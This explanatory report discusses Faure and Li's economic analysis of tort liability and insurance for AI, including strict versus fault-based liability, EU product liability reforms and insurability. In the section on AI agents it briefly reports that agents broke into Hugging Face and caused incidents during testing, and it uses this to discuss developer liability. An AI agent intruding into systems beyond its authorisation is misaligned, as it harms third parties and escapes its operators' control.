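# Michael Faure on tort liability and insurance for artificial intelligence

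## Michael Faure and the economic analysis of accidents

Michael Faure is a legal scholar who uses economics to study accidents, insurance and environmental harm. He earned a law degree at Antwerp in 1982, joined the Antwerp bar the same year, and later completed a master's degree at the University of Chicago, according to his Maastricht University staff profile, *Prof Dr Michael Faure (M.G.)*. In September 1991 he became professor of comparative and international environmental law at Maastricht and director of its research institute METRO. In February 2008 he also took up a half-time chair in comparative private law and economics in Rotterdam.

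The Maastricht chair has since ended. Faure reached retirement age and left on 1 May 2025, the date that Maastricht University's *Phasing out of METRO* also proposed for closing the institute, though he stayed on as a member of the university's private law institute. Erasmus University Rotterdam still lists his work, including eleven publications dated 2026. In April 2025, 54 scholars who had worked with him contributed to a volume in his honour, *By the End of the Day*. The title is a phrase he often uses when he sums up a discussion, and the first of the book's five parts deals with torts and insurance. (A tort is a wrong outside any contract for which the victim can claim damages.)

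Faure wrote all his papers on artificial intelligence with Shu Li, who was a postdoctoral researcher in law and AI at the University of Helsinki when the first of them appeared. Li is the first author of all but one. The first was Li and Faure (2022), *Motor Liability Insurance in a World with Autonomous Vehicles*. The same year, Faure and Li (2022) asked in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance* whether insurance against AI risks should be compulsory. Li, Faure and Katri Havu, a Helsinki legal scholar, asked who should be liable in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (2022). The later papers deal with EU legislation. Li and Faure (2024) examined the law that extends liability for defective products to software in *The Revised Product Liability Directive*. In *Does the EU Need an Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive?* (2025), they argued that the case for EU-wide liability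 rules on AI was weak, and in *The insurability of AI-related risks* (2025), they asked how the new EU rules affect insurance.

### A robot in a restaurant

Faure and Li explain who needs protection from what using the example of a restaurant robot that collapses one evening. The robot carries plates, and its software determines when to start and stop, and when to set down and collect dishes, from data the robot gathers as it moves around the room.

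Suppose, in the authors' example, that expensive dishes smash on the floor of a Michelin-starred restaurant and ruin the carpet. The owner has lost his own property, which lawyers call a first-party loss. If he wants protection against it, he buys cover for himself. If the plates instead land on a guest, ruin her Chanel dress and burn her skin, the loss is a third-party loss because it falls on someone outside the business. The owner then needs protection only against the risk that the law will make him pay her.

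That depends on why the robot fell. If the software had a design error, the guest would claim against the developer, the party that designs and builds the AI system, and the owner would have no liability to insure. If the software was sound and the developer had maintained it properly, but the owner ignored explicit instructions or used the robot for something it was not meant to do, the guest would claim against the restaurant. Some legal systems, however, might let the guest sue the restaurant even for a design error and leave the restaurant to recover the money from the developer.

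The example is simpler than many real accidents would be, because everyone in it knows why the robot fell. Li and colleagues warn that when many firms contribute to one AI system, it is hard to tell which of them caused a harm, and that opaque decision-making makes even the probability of harm hard to assess.

### Care, activity and residual risk

If the parties could bargain without friction and knew everything relevant, they would allocate each risk efficiently by contract, and legal rules would only add costs. But the guest has never met the developer and knows nothing about its software. Li and colleagues therefore treat liability as a way to create incentives where no bargain is possible. These incentives have to influence people and firms. They do not take up the idea of making an AI system a legal person that victims could sue, and they cite critics who object that it ignores human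 oversight and leaves open where the money for compensation would come from.

Accident law can use either of two basic rules. Under fault-based liability, or negligence, the injurer pays only if it took less than the required care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm even if it took the required care. The papers compare the two using a model from the economist Steven Shavell. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) judged the rules by the benefits that people get from their activities, minus what they spend on precautions and lose in accidents. For any given amount of activity, the best rule minimises the total cost of accidents and precautions.

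Write x for what an actor spends on precautions each time it acts, which is its care level. Write p(x) for the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h for the harm. One act then costs society

x + p(x)h.

More care raises the first term, the cost of precaution, and lowers the second, expected harm. The best care level, x\*, is the point at which spending one more euro on precaution reduces expected harm by one euro. Under strict liability the injurer pays both terms, so its costs equal society's costs and it chooses x\*.

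Fault-based liability can also induce due care. If the courts set the required care at x\*, an injurer who meets the standard pays only x\*. An injurer who falls short saves a little on precautions but must also pay for the harm, and that total is always higher than x\*. However, the fault rule induces due care only if courts know what due care is and can see whether the injurer took it.

Strict liability and fault-based liability have different effects on the activity level, meaning how often or how intensively an actor engages in the risky activity. Due care seldom eliminates the chance of an accident. The expected harm that remains, p(x\*)h, is the residual risk. Injurers bear it under strict liability and victims bear it under fault-based liability, and only the party that bears it has a reason to reduce its risky activity. A court could in theory solve this by holding a developer at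 fault for deploying its product too often. But Li and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely observe the factors that determine how much activity is too much, such as what the actor gains from it.

In an example invented for this report, a developer can test a system before each deployment for €60. Testing cuts the chance of a €10,000 harm from 2% to 1%, so expected harm falls from €200 to €100. Testing is worthwhile because it costs less than the €100 reduction in expected harm, and a well-informed court would treat it as due care.

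| Expected cost of one deployment | To society | To the developer, fault-based liability | To the developer, strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without testing | €200 | €200 | €200 |
| With testing | €160 | €60 | €160 |

The developer tests under either rule. Suppose a deployment is worth €100 to the developer. Under fault-based liability, the developer spends €60 on the test, keeps €40 and goes ahead. Other people bear €100 of expected harm, leaving society €60 worse off. Under strict liability, the same deployment would cost the developer €160, so it does not happen. Every deployment worth between €60 and €160 likewise goes ahead only under fault-based liability, at a net loss to society. Deployments worth more than €160 go ahead under both rules, as they should.

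Strict liability seems clearly preferable in this illustration because the victims have no decisions to make, but in many accidents victims' choices also affect the risk. To extend Faure and Li's restaurant example, suppose that the owner is strictly liable but can plead contributory negligence, a defence against victims who were careless themselves. A guest then still has a reason to keep her chair out of the robot's path, but no reason to eat there less often, because she is compensated for accidents that happen despite her care. Under fault-based liability, she bears the losses from those accidents herself and may prefer a restaurant with human waiters, while the owner can use the robot as much as he likes.

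No liability rule makes both sides choose the right activity level. Li and colleagues take this result from Shavell and add that splitting the residual risk does not reach the optimum either. With the numbers above, a developer who bore half of that risk would face a cost of €110 per tested deployment and would still go ahead with deployments worth between €110 and €160.

The choice of rule therefore depends on whose activity most needs restraint. Li and colleagues consider the case for strict liability strongest when an activity is extremely dangerous and adds little value. They prefer fault-based liability when care alone removes most of the danger, because reducing the activity would then bring little further benefit and strict liability might curb valuable uses.

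That last worry does not arise in the illustration, where strict liability stops only deployments that cost society more than they bring in. Strict liability would stop good ones too if part of the benefit went to people who do not pay the developer for it. For example, a deployment that costs €160 and is worth €120 to the developer and €80 to bystanders should go ahead, but under strict liability it would not. Faure and Li do say that AI has benefits for society at large, which economists call positive external effects. The worry deserves more weight when those effects are bigger, and they are presumably much bigger for a system that helps to diagnose cancer than for one that carries soup.

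Shavell has meanwhile moved further towards strict liability than the people who borrow his model. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2019) he accepted that courts should impose it only on dangerous activities. But courts generally also require the activity to be uncommon, and he thought this a mistake, because it exempts common dangers such as hunting, construction and the transmission of natural gas. An AI application would not, on this argument, escape strict liability merely because everyone had started to use it. (Shavell was not writing about AI. Which of the parties behind an AI system should face which rule is a question that Li and colleagues take up separately.)

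### Who can carry the risk

Besides deterrence, a second criterion in the papers is that risk should fall on those who can bear it or spread it. Shavell left this out of his 1980 article by assuming that everyone is risk neutral, and so indifferent between losing €100 for certain and facing a 1% chance of losing €10,000. Most people are risk-averse and would pay more than €100 to avoid that chance.

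How much extra a person would pay for insurance depends on the size of the possible loss and on what the person owns. The restaurant owner in Faure and Li's example can probably replace a carpet out of his own pocket, so he doesn't need to insure it. But he may not be able to pay a claim for serious burns. For that risk he might buy excess cover, which pays only for losses above, say, €100,000, and costs far less than a policy that also covers smaller ones.

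Shifting a risk to someone better able to bear it can benefit society even if it prevents no accidents. If someone would pay €120 to avoid a 1% chance of losing €10,000, their expected loss is €100 and bearing the risk costs them another €20. Shifting the risk to a party that cares only about the expected loss saves that €20. A developer with 10,000 deployments a year is a good candidate. It can expect about 100 accidents and €1 million in losses, and if the accidents are independent, actual losses will usually be within 20% of that figure. The developer can then add roughly €100 to the price of each deployment.

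Li and colleagues use this reasoning, along with deterrence, to explain why manufacturers became strictly liable for mass-produced goods. These firms are less risk-averse than their customers because they have assets, and they can spread losses through their prices. They also hold test results and risk reports that courts and consumers cannot easily obtain.

The second criterion matters less once insurance is available. If the guest has accident insurance or the restaurant has liability insurance, an insurer pools the risk, whichever party the law first assigns it to. Shavell (1982), in *On Liability and Insurance*, concluded that insurance markets make the two rules allocate risk more similarly, though they also change the incentive to take care. Li and colleagues infer that where people can insure, deterrence should be the main ground for choosing a rule. The inference holds only if insurers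 will sell the cover, which Faure and Li doubt for many AI risks. It also does not address uninsured firms whose assets are too small to pay for the harm they cause.

Insurance may also affect which rule is better. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability for firms would greatly increase duplicate cover and raise the total cost of insurance. In the restaurant, a guest with health insurance would pay twice for protection against the same burn, once through her own premium and again through a liability premium included in the price of her meal. Geistfeld accepts that strict liability might reduce risk, because fault can be hard to prove, but the people it is meant to protect would be worse off unless they valued the added safety more than the added insurance cost.

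This is a serious objection to the simple comparison above, because Shavell's 1980 model assumes a legal system that costs nothing to run. In the deployment example, strict liability saves society at most €100 on each deployment it prevents and nothing on those that go ahead, but every deployment that goes ahead would incur extra insurance costs. If most deployments are worth far more than €160, even a modest extra cost on each could outweigh the gain.

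Li and colleagues leave questions of distribution out of their analysis. If a deployment is worth €200, the developer tests it and goes ahead under either rule, and the same accidents happen. When someone suffers the €10,000 harm, the developer pays for it under strict liability, while the victim bears it under fault-based liability. The two outcomes are equally good for deterrence, so any argument that the victim should be paid regardless has to come from outside this model.

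## Who should be strictly liable for harm caused by AI

Li and colleagues assign liability according to what each party behind an AI system can do about the risk. They would make developers strictly liable. Backend operators, the firms that supply continuing services such as data, cloud computing or navigation, would also be strictly liable, whatever the AI system is for. Frontend operators, who decide when and how to use the system, would be liable only if they were at fault, unless they have substantial control over it and could do grave harm with it. If the restaurant robot relied on a map service, its developer and the map company would be strictly liable, and the restaurant owner would normally be liable only for carelessness.

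### Developers and backend operators

Software may matter more to a product's safety than the hardware around it, and the authors think only the developer can accurately judge both an algorithm's usefulness and its dangers. The developer can therefore avoid design risks at a lower cost than anyone else, and certainly than the victim. It also needs an incentive to limit its activity level, and it can usually spread losses as well as a manufacturer of mass-produced goods can, so the authors see no reason to treat software differently from those goods.

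Backend operators are a less familiar case. An autonomous car depends on data providers, cloud services, road managers and satellite navigation. If one of them fails, the car may crash even though its software was sound and its passenger did nothing wrong. The authors conclude that these operators help create the system as well as operate it. Because their work complements the developer's, it would be strange to apply different liability rules to them and the developer.

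The argument is weakest on backend operators. The authors reserve strict liability for frontend operators for grave dangers, because elsewhere it might curb useful activity, but they don't apply that test to backend operators. A cloud company may have thousands of customers and not know whether a given server is steering a car or booking appointments. Strict liability would give the company a reason to make its service more reliable, but it would do little to restrain dangerous uses in particular, because the company cannot tell which customers to charge more. The argument works better for a firm that makes maps only for autonomous cars and can judge the hazard.

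### Frontend operators

Frontend operators cannot change a system's main features, and most of the risk they add comes from careless use, which fault-based liability addresses. The exception for grave harm has precedents, since many legal systems already impose strict liability on people who keep dangerous animals, hazardous substances or vehicles. Li and colleagues would also count serious threats to fundamental rights as grave harm, even where courts cannot easily put a price on the harm. They treat whether the law should deter a risk as a separate question from how it should compensate the victims.

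The second condition is control. As a system does more by itself, its user makes fewer decisions, so holding the user liable can prevent fewer accidents. It always prevents some, because someone still has to maintain and update the system. Faure and his coauthors therefore expect the right rule to vary by sector, and they reject a single EU-wide rule for all frontend operators.

But the control condition fits the care level better than the activity level. A restaurant owner has little control over how a highly autonomous robot moves, but decides how many evenings it works. In Li and colleagues' model, strict liability exists to restrain the decision about how much to use the robot. A strictly liable developer could solve the problem by charging for each hour of use and including the expected harm in the price. If it sold the robot for a flat fee, the owner would have no reason to use it less.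 Li and colleagues mention prices as a way to spread losses, but do not consider how pricing would affect a user's activity level.

### Risks that nobody could predict

Li and colleagues argue that developers should be strictly liable only for risks that can be predicted from existing knowledge. They reason that a developer cannot guard against a danger nobody can foresee, so making the developer pay for it would deter little and would mostly discourage useful work.

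This limit is why they doubt that the development risk defence should be abolished. Under this defence, a producer does not pay if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was insufficient to discover the defect. The Expert Group, which advised the European Commission on liability for new technologies, proposed in 2019 to abolish the defence for producers of AI. The authors agree that a developer who can update a system should bear some of the risk of failing to do so in time. But they think continuing control justifies strict liability only for risks that are scientifically predictable at each moment. For other risks, the one good reason to abolish the defence would be that developers can bear the loss more easily than victims. They therefore treat the defence as a question of compensation more than of deterrence, and would rather compensate victims of unpredictable risks by some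 means other than liability.

This may underestimate what liability can do. A developer can know that new systems tend to have hidden defects without knowing which ones. Suppose that a release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a €1 million harm from a defect that no existing test can find, an expected loss of €1,000. For €300, the developer could invent a test that catches half of these defects. The test would prevent €500 of expected harm, a net gain to society of €200, but a developer protected by the defence would have no financial reason to pay for it. The authors themselves say that developers know their systems better than anyone, so developers could presumably discover much of the missing knowledge. The authors' limit on liability is sound where further research is hopeless, but it seems too generous where nobody has yet done the research.

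### What the authors criticised in the EU's plans

The Expert Group wanted to place losses on the most "appropriate" party. If a system had several operators, the Group would have made the one with more control over the risk strictly liable. The European Parliament's 2020 Resolution would have divided liability among operators according to their control. Li and colleagues object that both proposals are based on finding the cheapest cost-avoider among parties who are not alternatives to each other. When a restaurant's robot relies on a company's maps, the map company is always best placed to prevent errors in them, however much control the restaurant has over the robot. If the law holds only the restaurant liable, the map company has no reason to improve its maps, but everyone who influences the risk needs an incentive to reduce it.

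They also found the Resolution inconsistent about backend operators. Its draft rules made these operators strictly liable for high-risk systems and liable only if at fault for other systems. But elsewhere it proposed treating them as producers, who would be strictly liable whatever the risk. The authors prefer the second approach.

Their third worry was the high-risk category. The Resolution did not specify which systems belonged in it, while the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, a law on AI safety, had a long list. If legislators adopted that list, strict liability would reach far beyond the few things the law has traditionally treated as highly dangerous, such as nuclear power plants and certain chemicals. The new rules might also clash with existing national rules on dangerous activities.

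### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU eventually extended product liability to software. In 2024, Li and Faure examined the reform's effects on deterrence, risk-shifting and local preferences. The final text, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), follows the 2022 argument in some respects but not others.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, so AI developers count as manufacturers. It also covers some backend operators, because a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions counts as a component. The service's provider is strictly liable for defects if the manufacturer supplied or authorised the connection. This probably includes the provider of a navigation service built into an autonomous car, but not a road authority whose signals the car only reads.

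The rules cover less harm than the authors' theory does. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. Professional data and property used exclusively for work are excluded. If a design defect makes the restaurant robot fall over, the guest can claim for her burns and her dress, but the owner cannot claim for the carpet. Wagner (2024) sees no good reason to discriminate against businesses in this way. The rules also exclude purely financial losses. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells own-brand AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, is liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

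The biggest departure from strict liability is the need to prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how a product's ability to keep learning affects it. In the earlier example, a developer spent €60 testing its system and still faced a 1% chance of causing a €10,000 harm. If a court finds that the tested system was as safe as people could expect, the developer pays nothing for that harm and has the same incentives as under fault-based liability. Li and colleagues had warned that the defect requirement leaves product liability far from strict liability in the economic sense, and had asked legislators to make defects easier to prove.

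The Directive makes it easier for claimants to prove a defect and its causal link to the harm. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if the defendant does not comply, if the product broke a relevant safety rule, or if it obviously malfunctioned. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions. They help victims of defective systems, but they do not make a developer pay for accidents that a reasonably safe system still causes.

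The development risk defence remains available in a form close to the authors' view. To use it, a manufacturer must show that nobody could have discovered the defect at any time while the product was under its control, so it has to keep up with the science after the sale. It remains liable if it fails to supply a safety update. Member states that already deny the defence may continue to do so. Others may remove it only for specific kinds of products, in the public interest and no further than necessary.

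### The law in December 2026

In 2022 the Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) explains that courts would have presumed causation if the claimant showed that the defendant had broken a relevant law, that this fault had probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output had led to the damage. Claimants would also have gained access to documentation on high-risk systems, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). *The New EU Product Liability Directive* dates the withdrawal to February 2025, though it became formal only on 6 October 2025. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Commission saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the member states.

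The withdrawal matters most for claims against frontend operators. A guest who sues the robot's developer can use the new rules on disclosure and presumptions, but she must rely on national law if she sues the restaurant for misusing the robot. This fits Faure's preference for sector-specific rules, and Li and Faure argued in 2025 that the case for the proposal was weak. But fault-based liability works only if courts can find out who was careless, and the withdrawn directive would have helped them do so.

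Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law. Centre-right members replied that the AI Act was enough.

The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. Many will be late. In September, Baird (2026) counted three states that had finished and twelve with draft laws. Germany has since finished too; its parliament passed a law on 8 October. Austria still had no government bill on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. The delay affects victims because a directive generally does not bind private companies until a state has put it into national law. Jones Day, in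 *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), expects even states that meet the deadline to interpret and apply the rules differently.

### Shavell's objection: strict liability may not reduce accidents

Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that strict liability for manufacturers would not improve safety if every car drove itself and every accident involved two cars. If travellers A and B each lose $25,000 in a crash, it costs society $50,000. Without liability, each considers only their own $25,000 loss, so they travel too much and demand too little safety from manufacturers.

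Under strict liability, the maker of A's car pays for B's $25,000 loss and recovers the money from A through a charge per mile. But the maker of B's car pays for A's loss, so A's total cost is still $25,000 and A behaves as before. Shavell's solution is to make manufacturers pay the damages to the state.

| Rule for manufacturers | A's share of the charge, per accident | A's own uncompensated loss | Accident cost that A considers |
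|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Fault-based, car is safe enough | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Strict, damages go to the other traveller | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Strict, damages go to the state | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |

Fault-based liability does better in this model than ordinary strict liability because it makes manufacturers meet the proper safety standard, although it leaves A travelling too much.

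Li and colleagues do not respond to this model, but their framework allows a reply. The model's result depends on both parties doing the same thing and harming each other. When the victim is not operating the technology, such as a restaurant guest hurt by a robot or a pedestrian hit by a car, strict liability makes the manufacturer bear the whole harm. Shavell notes that most accidents are of this kind. The objection therefore leaves most of Li and colleagues' argument intact, but it is a real problem for collisions between autonomous cars and might become one for AI agents that harm each other's users.

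The authors could also reply that payments to the state leave victims uncompensated, but this reply is weaker because they think deterrence should come first where people can insure themselves. Shavell's proposal also qualifies the earlier result that no liability rule gets both sides' activity levels right, since that result assumes damages go to victims. If damages go to the state instead, injurers pay for the harm and victims still bear it, so both have a reason to limit their activity.

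### Geistfeld's objection: the cost of insuring twice

Geistfeld directs the warning about duplicate insurance at scholars who favour strict liability because opaque AI makes negligence and defects hard to prove. Like those scholars, Li and colleagues point to what courts cannot see. Their model suggests an answer to Geistfeld's warning, although they wrote four years earlier and do not give one themselves.

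In the earlier comparison, strict liability saved nothing on deployments that went ahead under both rules, because courts always knew whether the developer had tested. If courts instead detect a missing test only a quarter of the time, skipping the test costs the developer €50 in expected damages, less than the €60 test. The developer stops testing, and each deployment costs society €200 instead of €160. Strict liability would make the developer test again and save €40 on every deployment, including the most valuable ones. Where a deployment goes ahead under both rules, Geistfeld's objection therefore succeeds only if duplicate insurance costs more than €40.

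The duplication may also be smaller in Europe than it appears. The Directive lets anyone who has legally taken over a victim's rights bring the claim. That can include a health insurer that has paid for the victim's treatment. An insurer that recovers what it paid can charge lower premiums, although pursuing the claim costs money.

Geistfeld could reply, with good reason, that if disclosure and presumptions let courts detect a missing test more than 30% of the time, the developer will test even under fault-based liability, and the €40 saving disappears. The disagreement is ultimately about how often courts would miss carelessness after those reforms, and nobody has yet measured that for AI.

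### AI agents and human control

Li and colleagues based their 2022 article on the premise that AI would not be fully autonomous for the foreseeable future, so the law should focus on the people and firms involved. AI agents have weakened that premise. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) notes that agents have also caused incidents during testing, before commercial deployment.

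The authors did not write about such agents, but much of their argument still applies. Companies still train agents, run them, give them access to other systems and decide when to stop them, and these companies can respond to liability. The authors also expected liability to matter less for frontend operators as systems became more autonomous, so preventing harm would depend more on the liability of developers and backend operators. A laboratory that runs its own agent is the developer, frontend operator and backend operator at once, so there is no need to choose between them.

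The limit to predictable risks is harder to apply. A developer may be unable to predict that an agent will break into a particular company on a particular day, but still know that agents sometimes break into computer systems. If developers are liable only when they could predict the exact event, they will escape liability for much of what agents do. If predicting the general type of harm is enough, they will be liable for most of it, and for more after each publicised incident. The second reading fits the authors' purpose better, because a developer can restrict an agent's access without knowing what the agent would have done with it.

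EU product liability would not have helped Hugging Face under either reading, because companies cannot claim under the revised Directive. The Directive may also not cover a system that is still being tested, if nobody has yet placed it on the EU market or put it into service there. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability law that covers the testing and development of AI.

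## Whether AI risks can be insured

A developer or restaurant owner who may have to pay for an AI accident will often want to pass that risk to an insurer. Insurers will accept the risk only if they can price it and carry it at a premium that customers will pay, which is what economists mean by insurability. In 2022 Faure and Li expected insurers to be reluctant, mainly because AI losses are hard to predict.

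### The conditions of insurability

Insurers can take on risks because they pool many similar ones. An insurer with 10,000 restaurant owners as customers can predict its total losses much as the developer with 10,000 deployments could. The losses of a small pool are much less predictable, and its premiums may not cover even one large claim.

The insurer must also estimate how likely an accident is and what it would cost. Multiplying the two gives the actuarially fair premium, and the insurer adds its administrative costs to that. Insurers normally estimate the probability from past claims, but a new technology has few of them.

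A liability insurer has to predict the law as well as the technology, because it pays only when its customer is liable. If nobody knows whether courts will hold a restaurant or the developer liable for the restaurant's faulty robot, neither party's insurer can calculate a premium, even with perfect data on how often robots fall.

Customers also know more than the insurer about their own risk. Insurance is most attractive to those most likely to claim, a problem called adverse selection. An insurer that cannot tell safe robots from dangerous ones has to charge every owner the same. Owners of safe robots then find the cover too expensive and leave, so the average claim rises and the premium has to rise with it.

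Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once an insurer bears the loss. In the earlier example, a €60 test cut the expected harm from €200 to €100. With full cover at a flat premium, a developer who skips the test saves €60, and the insurer expects to pay out €100 more. If the insurer can check whether the developer tested, it can charge €100 for a tested deployment and €200 for an untested one, and the developer will test.

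Insurers can therefore counter both problems by matching premiums to each customer's risk and making precautions a condition of cover. But they need information about how each customer behaves, and Faure and Li think this may be extremely costly to get for digital risks. They also think risks are harder to tell apart in liability insurance than in first-party insurance, because the insurer knows its customer but not who the victims might be.

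### When the insurer does not know the odds

An insurer that is unsure of the probability or size of a loss may add a surcharge to the premium. Faure and Li call this uncertainty insurer ambiguity. Suppose an AI accident would cost €5 million and the insurer cannot tell whether its yearly probability is 0.05% or 0.5%. The fair premium is €2,500 at the lower probability and €25,000 at the higher one. If the insurer charges €25,000, an operator who believes the lower probability would have to pay ten times its expected loss, and will probably decline.

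The insurer could instead charge the midpoint, €13,750. But a bigger pool would not protect it from a wrong estimate, because the same error affects every policy. With 1,000 customers, it would collect €13.75 million. It should expect claims of €2.5 million if the lower probability is correct and €25 million if the higher one is, so it would gain or lose about €11 million. A cautious insurer will want a surcharge for taking that risk. The surcharge also makes adverse selection worse, because operators who know their systems are dangerous will still buy cover at €25,000.

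Faure has since put less weight on missing data. *The possibilities and limits of insurance as governance in insuring pandemics* (He, Faure and Liu 2023) points out that insurers covered commercial satellites and aircraft before they had any claims history for them. They used risk assessment instead of statistics and could add a surcharge for ambiguity. Missing data therefore makes cover expensive, but cover becomes unavailable only if customers refuse to pay the surcharge or insurers cannot model the risk at all.

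### Legal changes that would strain insurability

Faure and Li thought that three changes under discussion in the EU would make AI losses even harder to predict. One was liability for significant immaterial harm, which the 2020 Resolution proposed. For example, an operator's online advertising system might discriminate against someone. An insurer can find out what it costs to treat a burn, but it has much less information for pricing discrimination. One biased system could also produce claims from many of its users at once, though Faure and Li do not make this point.

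Another was abolishing the development risk defence, which would leave insurers to price dangers that science had not yet identified. This is a serious difficulty, but it does not always make a risk uninsurable. An insurer does not need to know what a hidden defect is if it knows how often new releases have one. However, AI systems change so fast that last year's rate may be little help in predicting next year's.

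The authors object most strongly to reversing the burden of proof on causation. The opacity of AI may make it impossible for a defendant to prove that its system did not cause the harm, and the defendant would then pay for accidents it did not cause. The authors find it easier to accept requiring a defendant to prove that it was careful, although this might amount to strict liability in practice.

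Suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian and drives off, and five companies run similar robots on that street. If none of them can prove that its robot was elsewhere, a company with excellent maintenance may have to pay for a rival's accident. Its insurer can no longer reward good maintenance with a much lower premium, because the claims against the company depend partly on how the other four behave.

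EU legislators were more cautious than the authors had feared. The revised Product Liability Directive generally keeps the development risk defence, does not cover discrimination as such, and lets defendants rebut its presumptions about causation. European insurers had lobbied for similar limits. According to Actuarial Post's *Insurance Europe paper on liability and AI*, their federation warned that removing defences or changing the burden of proof could make risks harder to insure. Because insurers gain from narrower liability, the cover they agree to sell is better evidence of what can be insured than their lobbying is.

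### What the new EU rules do for insurers

In 2025 Li and Faure found that the EU's new rules had made AI easier to insure in some ways and harder in others. The rules can help insurers assess AI risks properly. But they can also make losses less foreseeable, because they add legal and causal uncertainty and create problems of adverse selection and moral hazard. According to a summary in the Geneva Association's *Special issue on Legal & Economic Issues of Digital Technologies in Insurance* (2025), Li and Faure also worry about large-scale losses and want clear and balanced rules.

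The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems are the most promising source of information. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that these rules require technical documentation, conformity assessments and evidence of human oversight. An insurer could ask for the same file before quoting a premium, and they suggest that regulators should align the evidence required under the Act with the evidence insurers need. However, the duties take effect in phases, and any postponement delays the benefit to insurers. Systems outside the high-risk category don't need such a file.

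Insurance Europe, the insurers' federation, had complained that the proposed AI Liability Directive would leave victims unsure whether to sue under its fault-based rules or under product liability. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal, which ended that overlap. But insurers still face legal uncertainty because fault-based claims depend on national law. An insurer that covers serving robots in several countries has to predict how each country's courts will treat a careless restaurant.

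### What insurers have sold and refused to sell

Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. More than 90% saw a need for insurance against the risks of generative AI, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. This does not show that a market exists, because the cover might cost far more than the extra 10%.

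In the survey, demand was also higher among firms with high exposure to generative AI and firms that had suffered severe failures. Jia and colleagues read this as a possible sign of adverse selection. It is a weak sign, since firms that face more risk have good reason to buy more insurance. Such selection becomes a problem only if insurers cannot identify the riskier firms and charge them higher premiums.

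There is some evidence that AI risks cannot be insured. The Geneva Association (2025), an association of insurance companies, lists large average losses, very large maximum losses, and information asymmetry among the main obstacles to insuring generative AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that insurers do not know which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether customers have the safety controls they claim to have.

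Many American insurers have responded by excluding AI. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. CSIS also cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and no replacement product from state-licensed ("admitted") insurers.

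Approval lets an insurer exclude AI, but not every insurer has done so. Rosanes (2026) reported in September, in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, that most policies still do not mention AI. Customers may therefore learn whether they are covered only when they claim. Some British insurers are adding explicit AI cover to their main commercial policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

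Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found some position in public documents for 461 of the combinations. About 53% of these were claims to offer cover, 28% were unclear and 20% were exclusions. They treat the share with cover as an upper bound because they relied on marketing material, and actual contracts may provide less.

Insurers seem to have started with the AI risks they can measure, which fits Faure and Li's emphasis on predictability. Since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has backed guarantees that an AI system will perform at a stated level. An insurer can test that performance before it sells the policy and measure it afterwards. Seven products in the comparison cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as real data diverge from training data, although a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents found no case of it. Only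 three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent type of recent incident. Public incidents are a poor guide to insurance claims, however, because a firm has little reason to publicise a model that has slowly become less accurate.

Faure and Li were therefore right about insurers' reluctance, but it has not made AI risks generally uninsurable. An exclusion can even lead to a separate policy with its own price, as happened with cyber insurance. The bigger problem is the limited amount of cover. CSIS puts the limits of specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer, and reports that OpenAI has a total of about $300 million of cover. By comparison, Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds.

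### Losses that arrive together

Faure studied very large losses long before he wrote about AI. In the OECD's *Insurance and Expanding Systemic Risks*, published in 2003, he and Ton Hartlief asked whether insurers could cover emerging systemic risks from technology, pollution, disease and terrorism. Liability law matters because victims of a mass accident look for someone to sue, and that party's insurer may have to pay.

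A large pool of customers protects an insurer only if their losses are mostly independent. Suppose that 1,000 firms each face a 1% chance per year of losing €1 million to an AI failure. If the failures are independent, total losses will exceed €20 million in fewer than two years out of a thousand. If all the firms use the same model and any failure affects all of them at once, the insurer loses either nothing or €1 billion in a given year.

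| Invented example with 1,000 firms | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | €10 million | €10 million |
| Loss the insurer prepares for | €20 million | €1 billion |
| Capital needed on top of fair premiums | €10 million | €990 million |
| Premium per firm, with the cost of capital | €10,500 | €59,500 |

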